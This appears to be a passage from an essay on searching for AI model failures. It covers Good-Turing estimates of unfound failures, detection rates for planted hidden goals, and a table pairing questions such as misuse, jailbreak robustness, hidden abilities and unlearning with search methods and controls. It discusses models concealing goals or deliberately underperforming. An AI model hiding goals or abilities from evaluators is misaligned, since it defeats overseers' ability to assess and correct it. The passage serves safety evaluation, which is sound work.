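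An evaluator with only one search can count the failures that the search found exactly once. Dividing this count by the total number of successes gives the Good-Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the chance that the next success will expose a new failure. For search B, the estimate is 7 in 12, so the search is worth continuing. For search A, it is zero because the search has run out of failures it can easily find, but eight others remain.

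Evaluators can combine searches that differ in search space and objective, since these should have less similar blind spots. They can also plant failures and count how many the search finds. Anthropic's investigator agents found a planted hidden goal in 13% of single runs and 42% of pooled ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and that the agents would find it at the same rates, with no false alarms. The chance falls to 8.8% if a single run finds nothing, and to 6.1% if a pooled run finds nothing. Both changes are small, and they would be smaller if real hidden goals were harder to find than planted ones.

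### Matching the search to the question

*PropensityBench* distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. Measuring each calls for a different search, and the choice of search also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. For five common questions, the table gives a reasonable starting point, the most important controls, and the meaning of a null result, in which the search finds nothing.

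| Question | Suitable search spaces | Controls | Meaning of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone who has the weights misuse the model? | Free vectors and text, plus fine-tuning | Tune each attack separately. Check that harmful answers are correct. | Fairly strong evidence if well-tuned fine-tuning also fails, but only for the budget tested |
| Could someone who can only send text misuse it? | Token strings, human-written jailbreaks, and prompt generators such as those of Li and colleagues | Use the deployed system's real filters. Include attacks the developer didn't train against. Report technique coverage. | The techniques tested failed at this budget. Others may work. |
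| Will the behavior occur in ordinary use? | Real or realistic queries, and categories of queries such as those of Rahn and colleagues | Reword the prompts, sample many replies, and weight finds by how often users send similar prompts. | With n random real queries, the rate is probably below 3/n. An optimized search that finds nothing sets no such limit. |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Solved examples, prewritten openings of replies and shared soft prompts, plus fine-tuning and steering | Test on held-out questions. Try the same methods on models with planted locks. | Weak evidence unless the methods reliably open similar locks |
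| Did unlearning remove the knowledge? | Reworded questions and shared soft prompts, plus fine-tuning on unrelated text | Keep answers out of the objective. Repeat the search on a model that never learned the material. | These methods didn't recover the knowledge, though it may still be in the weights. |
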